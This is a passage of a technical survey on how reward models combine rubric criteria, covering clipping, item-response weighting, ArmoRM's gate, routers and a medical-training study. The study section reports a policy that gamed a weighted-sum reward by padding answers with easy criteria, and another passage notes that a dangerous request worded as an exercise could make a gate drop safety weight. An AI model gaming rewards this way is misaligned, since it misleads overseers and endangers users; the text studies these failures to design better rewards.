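Most of these improvements are small. On PointRubric with the stronger judge, the gain over raw scores is two of 417 groups. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the upper limit. Across the four settings, the method ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly with both limits and 1,004 with the upper limit alone. The usual failure seems to be that one very high score lifts a response above a better one.

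The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and three training runs per method. The untrained model got 43.3 on WritingBench, a writing test scored from 10 to 100. Training raised this to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with the judge's probability of "Yes", and 52.2 with clipped scores. They did not train a model on plain yes/no verdicts, the usual choice for rubrics, so we don't know whether clipping beats those.

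PointRubric's official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. The true ranking in this test used the same weights, yet they did better than equal weights in only four of the ten settings and worse in another four. A nominal weight of 3 has an effect of 3Δₖ, which may be more or less than three times that of a soft criterion. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings, because the network could take the judge's gains into account.

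### Treating criteria like exam questions

Clipping keeps the nominal weights and limits the scores. Yazdani and colleagues drop the nominal weights and estimate the quality of a response from the pattern of criteria it meets. They borrow the method from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from the questions the student answered correctly. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each response has an unknown quality z. The probability that the response meets the criterion is

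P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A response whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance, and a higher discrimination makes the curve steeper. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates it as the policy improves. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts, starting from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution around 0.

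The choice of curve matters a lot. With the logistic curve σ in place of Φ, the method would rank responses by Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j. That is an ordinary weighted sum with discrimination as the weight, and difficulty plays no part in the ranking. With Φ, a verdict's weight is

a · φ(u) / (P(1 − P)), with u = a(z − b)

where φ is the normal density. For a discrimination of 1, the weight is 1.60 when the response has an even chance and 2.43 when the difficulty is two units above or below its quality. A verdict counts for more the further the criterion lies from the response's level. Yazdani and colleagues prove that once two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points can make the best use of the verdicts at every level of quality.

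In an example with five criteria, the difficulties are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, every discrimination is 1, and the prior on quality is standard normal. Two responses that each meet four criteria would both score 0.8 with equal points. Under this model, the response that fails the hardest criterion gets an estimated quality of 0.94 and the one that fails the easiest gets 0.60, because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence against a response that otherwise looks good.

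Passing a very hard criterion can be strong evidence too. In another of their cases, a response that meets one hard criterion can outrank a response that misses it but meets two criteria of difficulty 0. With the same settings as above, the hard criterion needs a difficulty of about 4, which a response of average quality would meet about 3 times in 100,000. Unlike with clipping, there is no upper limit on how much such an unlikely pass can count, so a judge that wrongly passes a response on a very hard criterion could raise its reward a lot.

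Yazdani and colleagues deliberately corrupted verdicts to test how well the method tolerates errors. When the errors affected only some of the criteria, their reward stayed closer to the error-free one than a simple count of criteria did. The count did slightly better when errors affected all criteria equally or favoured long responses.

They then trained policies with GRPO on four sets of rubrics. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average share of rubric points rose from 70.0% before training to 73.8% with the usual weighted sum and 75.5% with their method, even though the weighted sum trains directly on rubric points. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the advantage did not appear with the other two policies. Their method's share of criteria met was 0.2 points below the weighted sum's with one and 0.1 points above it with the other. Their method produced shorter responses with all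 three policies.

The estimated discriminations added very little. The method predicted a held-out verdict from the others with an accuracy of 79.5, where guessing gives 50, and setting every discrimination to 1 gave 79.4. This fits the older finding that equal weights do nearly as well when the criteria tend to rise and fall together. The clearer practical benefit is that fewer criteria need judging. A criterion is most informative about responses whose quality is close to its difficulty, so the method can choose which criteria to send to the judge. With only half of the criteria judged, the policy came within 0.1 points of the one trained on a weighted sum of all of them.

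All this assumes that a rubric's criteria measure one shared quality, so that a better response is more likely to meet each one. This is roughly right for the rubrics tested, where the estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. The assumption fails when criteria conflict, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities in such cases.

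A more basic problem is that the method weights a criterion by how much it reveals about overall quality, but a criterion can matter for other reasons. If good and bad medical answers were equally likely to warn about a drug interaction, the criterion for that warning would get a low discrimination and hardly affect the reward, even though a doctor might consider it the most important one in the rubric.

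## Weights that depend on the prompt: gated reward models

A reward model with fixed weights uses the same formula to rank answers to a maths problem and answers to a request for dangerous chemicals. A gating network keeps the criteria but computes their weights from each prompt, so nobody has to write a rubric.

Suppose a reward model scores responses on correctness and safety. Response A gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for safety, and response B gets 0.6 and 0.9.

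| Prompt | Weights (correctness, safety) | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem, gated | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.63 | A |
| Risky request, gated | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.81 | B |
| Either prompt, fixed | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.72 | B |

Choosing different fixed weights wouldn't solve this. A leads by 0.3 on correctness and trails by 0.6 on safety, so it wins on both prompts if correctness carries more than two thirds of the weight and loses on both if correctness carries less.

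The maths row could arise in practice, even though answers to maths problems are rarely dangerous. A safety head is trained on little maths, so its scores for maths answers may differ for no good reason, and a gate can lower the weight on those scores.

### How ArmoRM computes a score

The best-known gated reward model is ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which Wang, Xiong and colleagues released in 2024. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Bradley–Terry reward model, froze it, and added a small layer that scores the criteria and a small gating network. ArmoRM scores response y to prompt x in five steps.

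1. The frozen network processes the prompt followed by the response. Its internal state after the prompt's last token is f(x), and its state after the response's last token is f(x, y).
2. The scoring layer turns f(x, y) into 19 criterion scores sᵢ. Five come from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset about code. There is also one for safety, and three are overall ratings from other datasets.
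3. The gating network turns f(x) into 19 numbers zᵢ, and the softmax function converts these into weights: gᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ. The weights are always positive and add up to 1.
4. A correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score s_v from every criterion score: s′ᵢ = sᵢ − λᵢ s_v.
5. The total is R = Σᵢ gᵢ s′ᵢ.

The gate doesn't require an extra pass through the large network. In this type of model, each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so f(x) is already available and is the same for every response to a prompt. The weights are therefore also the same, and a policy can't raise its reward by writing responses that change them.

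The gating network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and about 6 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the model's total.

### Why verbosity can count against a response

Wang and colleagues found that most of the criterion scores rise with verbosity. Softmax can't produce negative weights, so any mixture of such scores would favour long responses. The correction in step 4 is meant to prevent this.

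They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with the verbosity score across the responses in UltraFeedback. Rank correlation gives no simple formula for λᵢ, but ordinary correlation does:

Cov(sᵢ − λᵢ s_v, s_v) = 0, so λᵢ = Cov(sᵢ, s_v) / Var(s_v)

Each criterion's λ is the slope of a line that predicts the criterion score from the verbosity score. If helpfulness rises by 0.4 for each extra point of verbosity, λ for helpfulness is 0.4.

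Substituting the correction into the total gives

R = Σᵢ gᵢ (sᵢ − λᵢ s_v) = Σᵢ gᵢ sᵢ − (Σᵢ gᵢ λᵢ) s_v

Verbosity is one of the 19 criteria, so it also appears in the first sum, with weight g_v. Its final coefficient is

g_v − Σᵢ gᵢ λᵢ

and every other criterion keeps the weight gᵢ that the gate gave it. The coefficient on verbosity is negative whenever the weighted average of the λs is larger than the gate's own weight on verbosity.

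Suppose the gate weights are 0.6 for correctness, 0.3 for coherence and 0.1 for verbosity, and the λs are 0.5, 0.2 and 1 (the formula above makes λ for verbosity 1). The final coefficient on verbosity is 0.1 − (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = −0.36, although its gate weight is positive. The coefficients on correctness and coherence remain 0.6 and 0.3, so the three add up to 0.54 instead of 1. In the demonstration that Wang and colleagues published with the model, the coefficient on verbosity is −0.11.

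The λs are the same for every prompt, but the total penalty grows when the gate puts more weight on criteria whose scores are closely tied to length. The λs also reflect how length and quality are related in UltraFeedback. On a prompt that needs a long answer, such as a request for a full proof, the same correction penalizes responses that are long for good reason.

### Training the gate on preference pairs

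No dataset lists the right weights for each prompt, so the gate has to learn them indirectly. Wang and colleagues used about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, kept everything except the gate frozen, and minimised

−log σ( β (R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)) )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with an extra trainable multiplier β, which starts at 100. The multiplier is needed because the criterion scores lie roughly between 0 and 1 and the gate's weights add up to 1, so the totals for two responses may differ by only 0.05. The logistic function turns a difference of 0.05 into a probability of 0.51, but multiplying by 100 raises the difference to 5 and the probability to 0.99.

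Let dᵢ be the chosen response's lead on corrected criterion i, and D = Σᵢ gᵢ dᵢ its lead on the total. For one pair, gradient descent pushes zᵢ in proportion to

(1 − σ(βD)) · gᵢ · (dᵢ − D)

When developers fit fixed weights by logistic regression, a criterion's weight rises if the chosen response scored higher on it than the rejected one. In a gated reward model, the chosen response's lead on the criterion must also exceed its lead in total score, because the weights always add up to the same sum.

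If an annotator prefers A for the maths problem and the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, then D = −0.06, ignoring the verbosity correction. The last two factors multiply to 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.06) = 0.216 for correctness and 0.4 × (−0.6 + 0.06) = −0.216 for safety, so weight moves from safety to correctness. The gate computes the weights from features of the prompt, so they also shift for prompts with similar features. Pairs about risky requests move weight from correctness to safety for prompts like those.

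The factor gᵢ also means that once a criterion's weight falls close to zero, the weight barely changes, even if the criterion would be useful.

After saving the frozen network's features, Wang and colleagues trained the gate in less than ten minutes on a single graphics card.

### What the gate added

To test the gate, Wang and colleagues also learned a single set of weights for all prompts, keeping the criterion scores, verbosity correction and training setup the same. The table compares both versions with the Bradley–Terry model used as their starting point. "Chat Hard" contains pairs in which the worse response is difficult to spot, and "prior sets" are older test sets that count half as much as the other categories in the overall score.

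| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting Bradley–Terry model | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| 19 criteria, learned fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| 19 criteria, gated weights | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

(The figure of 90.8 for ArmoRM given earlier leaves out the prior sets.)

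With fixed weights, splitting the score into 19 criteria added only 1.3 points. The gate added another 4.1, of which 3.2 came from Chat Hard. On ordinary chat, the gate lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 96.9%. Fixed weights were already nearly perfect there, so changing them could hardly raise accuracy but could lower it considerably.

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so it can't favour a particular response except through the 19 scores. The improvement must therefore come from the choice of weights, but the test doesn't show how finely the weights need to vary with the prompt. Wang and colleagues didn't try, say, one set of weights for chat, one for safety and one for code, which might have produced much of the improvement.

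### How a gated total differs from a fixed sum

For any one prompt, the gated total is still an ordinary weighted sum. A high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another, and the gate's weights determine the trade-off. A developer who looked only at responses to the maths problem couldn't tell the gated model from a fixed one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because the weights change only between prompts.

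Totals for different prompts may not be comparable. A's 0.84 on the maths problem comes almost entirely from correctness, while B's 0.81 on the risky request comes mostly from safety. The verbosity correction makes totals even less comparable, because the coefficients add up to a different number for each prompt. Training doesn't fix this, since the loss only compares two responses to the same prompt. This doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling or GRPO, which also compare responses to a single prompt. But a developer who filters training data by keeping every response above 0.8 would apply a different standard to each prompt. Setting thresholds on the separate criterion scores avoids the changing weights.

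Gated weights are also harder to check. NVIDIA's five fixed weights fit on one line, and anyone can object to them. A gated model has a different set for every prompt, and averaging them can mislead. The two gated sets in the first example average to 0.6 and 0.4, and a developer who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that the model prefers B for the maths problem. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for inspecting the insides of reward models. The direction that represents ArmoRM's gated total in the network's internal state changes with the prompt, so the library analyses the 19 criteria separately or takes their plain average.

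The most serious risk is that the gate assigns the wrong weights to an unfamiliar prompt. Suppose someone words a request for a dangerous synthesis as a chemistry exercise, and the gate assigns it the weights for a maths problem. A then beats B by 0.84 to 0.63, even though the safety head gave A a score of only 0.3, because the gate gave safety almost no weight. The developer couldn't spot the mistake from the output alone, because softmax returns positive weights that add up to 1 for any input. If a company uses the reward model to choose among responses for the public, users can influence the weights through their prompts, deliberately or not.

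### ArmoRM against newer models

ArmoRM topped RewardBench when it came out, but that benchmark is no longer a good measure of the best models. Malik and colleagues found that leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on its successor, RewardBench 2. The new test is harder partly because the model has to pick the best of four responses instead of two, so random guessing scores 25%. It also uses mostly previously unpublished prompts. RewardBench took its prompts from existing tests, and some of those prompts ended up in training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the second version of one widely used set of preference pairs dropped 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts.

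*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares ArmoRM with other models on seven benchmarks. The three Skywork and NVIDIA models in the table produce a single score and have no gate.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 90.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, 70 billion | 93.9 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
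| Skywork-Reward-V2 (largest dataset), 8 billion | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |

The best Skywork model is the same size as ArmoRM but scores 7.4 points higher on RewardBench and 20 points higher on RewardBench 2. Even the smallest Skywork model has a higher average than ArmoRM, though it scores lower on both versions of RewardBench.

The comparison shows how well a single-score model can perform with better data, but it isn't evidence against gating itself. The Skywork models learned from at least 26 million carefully filtered preference pairs, about 26 times as many as ArmoRM's gate, and nobody seems to have trained a gated model on data of that size and quality. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* likewise attributes the lower accuracy of multi-criterion models to a shortage of detailed ratings.

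The verbosity correction may have worked to some extent. RM-Bench groups its pairs by how well style predicts the better response, and in the "hard" pairs the worse response has the more impressive style. ArmoRM's accuracy dropped from 80.4% on easy pairs to 55.8% on hard ones. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which has no such correction, dropped from 92.2% to 47.8%. NVIDIA's older 340B model, which gives verbosity a negative weight, scored close to ArmoRM, with 81.0% on easy pairs and 56.1% on hard ones. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The best Skywork model had no explicit penalty and dropped only from 97.6% to 93.5%.

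Researchers still use ArmoRM, sometimes without its gate. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to rate trained policies on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, then takes an unweighted average of the three scores.

### One set of weights for each type of prompt

A developer can make the weights depend on the prompt without using a neural network to set them. In its 2023 paper on the Llama 2 chat models, Meta described switching between two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

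The tag works like a gate whose only possible weights are 0 and 1, but the threshold depends on the response, so it resembles a veto. On an untagged prompt, one response might get 0.10 from the safety model while another gets 0.70 from the helpfulness model, which puts their rewards on different scales. ArmoRM's gate avoids this by giving all responses to a prompt the same weights.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses three sets of weights to train agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. It scores each run on four criteria: whether the agent used tools safely, passed safe inputs to them, gave a safe final response, and helped the user. Each score ranges from −1 to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores divided by the sum of the weights. The last column of the table gives the reward for an agent that simply refuses, assuming a refusal scores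 1 on each of the three safety criteria and −1 on helpfulness.

| Type of task | Tool use | Tool inputs | Response | Helpfulness | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.33 |

The same behaviour earns full marks on a harmful task and a negative reward on a benign one. All the weights fit in a table of twelve numbers, so anyone can check them, but using the table requires knowing the type of each task. Loye and colleagues knew the types because they specified one each time they had a language model create a task. Prompts from real users would need a classifier, which could make the same kinds of mistakes as a gate.

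They trained policies with GRPO on 2,353 tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. Harmful tasks made up 85% of the training set, so helpfulness usually had a weight of zero, which may explain some of the loss in accuracy.

Loye and colleagues also tried finer weights, which a language model wrote for each task along with its rubric, but these did no better than fixed weights. Across three policies, safety was 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with fixed weights, and tool-use accuracy differed by at most 1 point either way. Loye and colleagues describe the fixed weights as a single set for all tasks, but their appendix gives the three sets above, so it's unclear which fixed weights the finer ones were compared with.

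RUBAS and ArmoRM choose criteria differently, which explains why their results seem to conflict. ArmoRM applies the same 19 criteria to every prompt, so its gate has to lower the weights on the code criteria when the prompt is about poetry. In RUBAS, each task has its own rubric, which already leaves out irrelevant criteria, so there is less need to adjust the weights.

### Choosing one reward model for each comparison

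Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, applied the same idea to whole reward models instead of criteria. They combined four small reward models with different strengths. For each pair of responses, a router predicts which model will judge the pair correctly, and only that model runs. This takes less compute than running all four and taking a vote.

Their router reads both responses as well as the prompt, because a reward model's reliability can depend on the responses it compares. But this means that different pairs from one prompt can go to different models. One model might rank A above B, another B above C and a third C above A, leaving no consistent order. Wu and Lu can accept this because they train policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that learns from preference pairs and needs no overall score.

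They trained the router on 50,402 pairs for which the better response was known, then tested it on new pairs from one of the training datasets and on pairs from RewardBench 2. They kept only pairs that at least one of the four models judged correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%.

| Accuracy (%) | Familiar data | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| Majority vote of all four | 83.2 | 85.6 |
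| Router | 90.3 | 87.9 |

On familiar data the router beat the best single model by almost 9 points. On RewardBench 2 its lead shrank to about 8 of 2,939 pairs. It got 86.8% of maths pairs and 65.6% of precise-instruction pairs right, whereas one of the four models alone got 90.1% and 70.9%. The router hadn't learned to send all of those pairs to that model. A router differs from ArmoRM's gate, but both learn from existing preference data which scores to trust, so a gate may well weaken in the same way on new kinds of prompts.

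Wu and Lu solve this by updating the router while the policy trains. Each time the router chooses a reward model, it receives feedback based on the policy's DPO loss, which is low when the policy already favours the response that the reward model preferred. This is questionable evidence of the reward model's quality, since it favours reward models that agree with the policy. In a test that replayed the RewardBench 2 pairs, updating raised the router's accuracy from 87.9% to 88.2%, or about nine more correct pairs.

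The policies also improved slightly. With the updated router, the policy beat its starting version in 63.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.9% with the best single reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 74.5%.

### Weights for different users

The right weights may depend on the person as much as on the prompt. For the same prompt, one user may want a short answer and another every detail. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that if groups of people disagree, a single Bradley–Terry score leaves an error that even the largest model can't remove, and that this error grows with the disagreement.

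MiCRo has several heads and a router that weights them according to the prompt. It learns from ordinary preference pairs, without ratings on named criteria, so each head stands for an unnamed group of people with similar tastes. MiCRo also averages probabilities where ArmoRM averages scores:

P(A beats B | x) = Σₖ gₖ(x) · σ( rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B) )

where rₖ is the score from head k. This can change the winner. Suppose a head with a weight of 0.3 puts A ahead by 10 points, and a head with a weight of 0.7 puts B ahead by 1. Averaging the scores gives A a lead of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3, which means a 91% chance of winning. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.49, so B is narrowly ahead. However extreme a head's scores are, it can't add more than its weight.

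In a second stage, Shen and colleagues add a description of what the user wants to the prompt and train the router to use it. For each training pair, they multiply every head's weight by e^(−L/τ), where L is the head's loss on that pair and τ sets how fast the weights move, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Heads that predicted the user's choice gain weight. They then train the router to reproduce the new weights. About 50 examples for each kind of preference were enough.

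The table gives accuracy at predicting which of two responses does better on a stated criterion. In the RPR dataset, every pair of responses comes with the criterion the user cares about, such as clarity or humour.

| Accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| Several heads, fixed weights | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| MiCRo | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| ArmoRM | 71.1 | 84.0 |

Weights that depend on the prompt and the user's description added 2.3 points on HelpSteer2 and 3.8 on RPR. ArmoRM did better on RPR, but it is a larger model and needed more than 500,000 detailed ratings. Choosing MiCRo's best head for each criterion in hindsight would have scored 92.1% on RPR, about 10 points more than the router. The heads had learned the right distinctions, but the router often failed to pick the right one.

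The weights are also hard to interpret because the heads have no names. To understand a weight of 0.6 on head 3, a developer first has to work out which responses that head favours, which isn't necessary for a weight on a named criterion such as safety. Shen and colleagues warn that a head could learn harmful preferences, and suggest testing each one on safety data and switching off any that favour the wrong responses.

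Letting users state the weights themselves avoids both problems, and no gate has to infer what they want. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) presents MAESTRO, which trains a single policy on prompts that begin with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The reward is the sum of the scores weighted by exactly those percentages, which vary during training so that the policy learns to follow different instructions. But the percentages are only nominal weights, and the effective weights may be quite different.

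## When a high score on one criterion makes up for failure on another

Suppose a reward model weights correctness at 0.5, coherence at 0.2 and safety at 0.3. Response A is correct and clear but unsafe, while Response B is safe but makes several mistakes.

| Response | Correctness | Coherence | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

A wins, so training would push the policy towards unsafe responses like A. This is called compensation, because a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another. Developers often want compensation, since a correct answer in clumsy prose should usually beat an elegant wrong one. But it causes trouble when a criterion, such as safety, is a requirement.

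### How much weight a requirement needs

Let safety be a yes/no criterion with weight w_s, and let the other criteria have scores from 0 to 1 and weights that add up to W. The best possible unsafe response scores W, and the worst possible safe one scores w_s. Every safe response therefore beats every unsafe one exactly when

w_s > W

If the weights add up to 1, the safety weight has to be more than 0.5. Raising it to 0.51 and reducing the other two to 0.35 and 0.14 gives A a score of 0.49 and B a score of 0.78.

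With these weights, a safe response that is completely wrong and incoherent scores 0.51 and also beats A. That ranking may be right for a dangerous request. But if the judge wrongly scores an excellent, harmless answer as unsafe, that answer will also score below the incoherent one.

A heavy safety weight also weakens the signal about the other criteria, because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. For example, a group might contain two safe and two unsafe responses, with one response in each pair earning full marks on the other criteria and one earning half marks. With a safety weight of 0.3, the better safe response leads the worse one by 1.52 standard deviations. The lead falls to 0.87 with a weight of 0.51, and to 0.10 if safety outweighs everything else ten to one. This effect disappears when every response in the group is safe.

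If several yes/no criteria have a strict order of priority, each one needs more weight than all the lower ones combined, as with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. With ten criteria, the top one needs more than 256 times the weight of the bottom one.

Giving safety enough weight to override the other criteria is even harder when scores are graded. A 0.1 difference in safety changes the reward by only 0.1 × w_s, so safety would need more than ten times the combined weight of the other criteria to override them, and no finite weight is enough for every possible difference. If the scores are log-probabilities, which are unbounded, one very confident score on format could outweigh safety at any weight.

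Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the ranking of individual responses, not the ranking of average rewards. Suppose a policy can refuse, which earns full marks for safety and nothing else, or attempt an answer that is safe half the time and earns 80% of the credit on the other criteria. With a weight of 0.51 on safety and 0.49 on everything else, refusing earns 0.51 and attempting earns 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.65 on average. Training would favour attempting, although half the attempts are unsafe. For refusing to earn more, safety would need more than 1.6 times the weight of everything else combined.

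### A policy that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reported how compensation can affect a medical policy. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions whose rubrics mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. The reward was the usual weighted sum of yes/no verdicts.

They scored the policy on two measures. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These measure whether a response makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

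Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller policy's training, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

For the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury a referral in verbose text.

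In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the reward however hard the criterion is to meet. If the weights are equal, a reminder to drink water adds as much as a correct decision about emergency care, and a small model can produce the reminder far more reliably. A policy that can't reliably make the correct decision can therefore increase its reward by adding content that meets easy criteria.

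### Reading the incentive before training

The researchers checked this explanation without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward, which ranges from 0 to 100, changed. The last two columns show rewards that group the criteria, as explained below.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
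| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Merely naming an item raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by less than one. An answer with both edits would score higher than the original.

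Grouping the criteria removed most of the reward for naming things, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward only slightly. This is probably because a group adds nothing to the reward until the response meets all of its criteria. If the untrained model's answer had already failed a group, deleting more of the answer could not lower the reward from that group.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

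The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model sorted 32 criteria into emergency recognition, possible causes, expected examinations and clear communication. It then rewrote each group as one description with a failure clause. For instance, a response fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

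A group earns its weight only if the response meets all its criteria and doesn't trigger the failure clause:

R = Σₖ Wₖ gₖ / Σₖ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and gₖ is 1 if the group passes and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the policy meets each criterion independently, with probability pⱼ for criterion j. A small increase in its chance of meeting criterion i then raises the expected reward in proportion to

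Wₖ · Πⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ

where the product covers the other criteria in the group. If there are two others and the policy meets each 90% of the time, the product is 0.81. If it meets one of them only 20% of the time, the product is 0.18. Easy points are therefore worth little while the policy keeps missing the hard one.

The table compares this with other changes to the reward, all for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The trained results are averages over three training runs.

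| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
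| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Judge's overall rating from the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Moderate changes to the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones together would have carried only about 38% of the positive weight even after tripling, so a policy could easily make up for missing one of them.

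A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the untrained model. Weaker penalties left appropriateness at 26 to 28, and the strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, mainly by stopping the policy from changing. ProRubric with a medium penalty reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, which may be a better compromise than either reward without a penalty.

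To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned the model on example responses released with the rubrics, each the highest-scoring of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score was 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's, so the training data did not by itself lower these scores. If a stronger model wrote the responses, that could explain much of the gain. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%. A developer who cared only about the two measures in the table would still have done better with fine-tuning than with any of these rewards.

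Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Both trained policies still scored well below the untrained model, partly because the reward still sums the group scores, so the policy gets more reward by writing more.

The results don't show that all-or-nothing groups are necessary. ProRubric with four levels of credit per group scored 36.3, and an overall rating from the judge did as well as ProRubric. The researchers conclude only that none of the better rewards is a sum of separate criterion scores.

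The row with one added criterion supports a different explanation. That criterion asks whether a response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the user. Adding it to the plain weighted sum helped almost as much as grouping did. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier blamed a similar reversal on rubrics that leave out important failures. The researchers object that the added criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The improvement is therefore unsurprising, but it also shows that a weighted sum can reward appropriateness if the rubric includes it. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score to 43.1, so the two remedies work together.

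### What a model judged, and where the effect appeared

Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the responses on both measures. On earlier responses that physicians had labelled, it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure). Its agreement was much lower on criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57.

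Appropriateness scores from other judges also fell, but by different amounts. GPT-5.6-luna's scores fell from 33.7 to 14.4, while scores from Doubao-lite, which is in the same family as the judge used in training, fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. When judges compared answers directly without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 65.7% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%.

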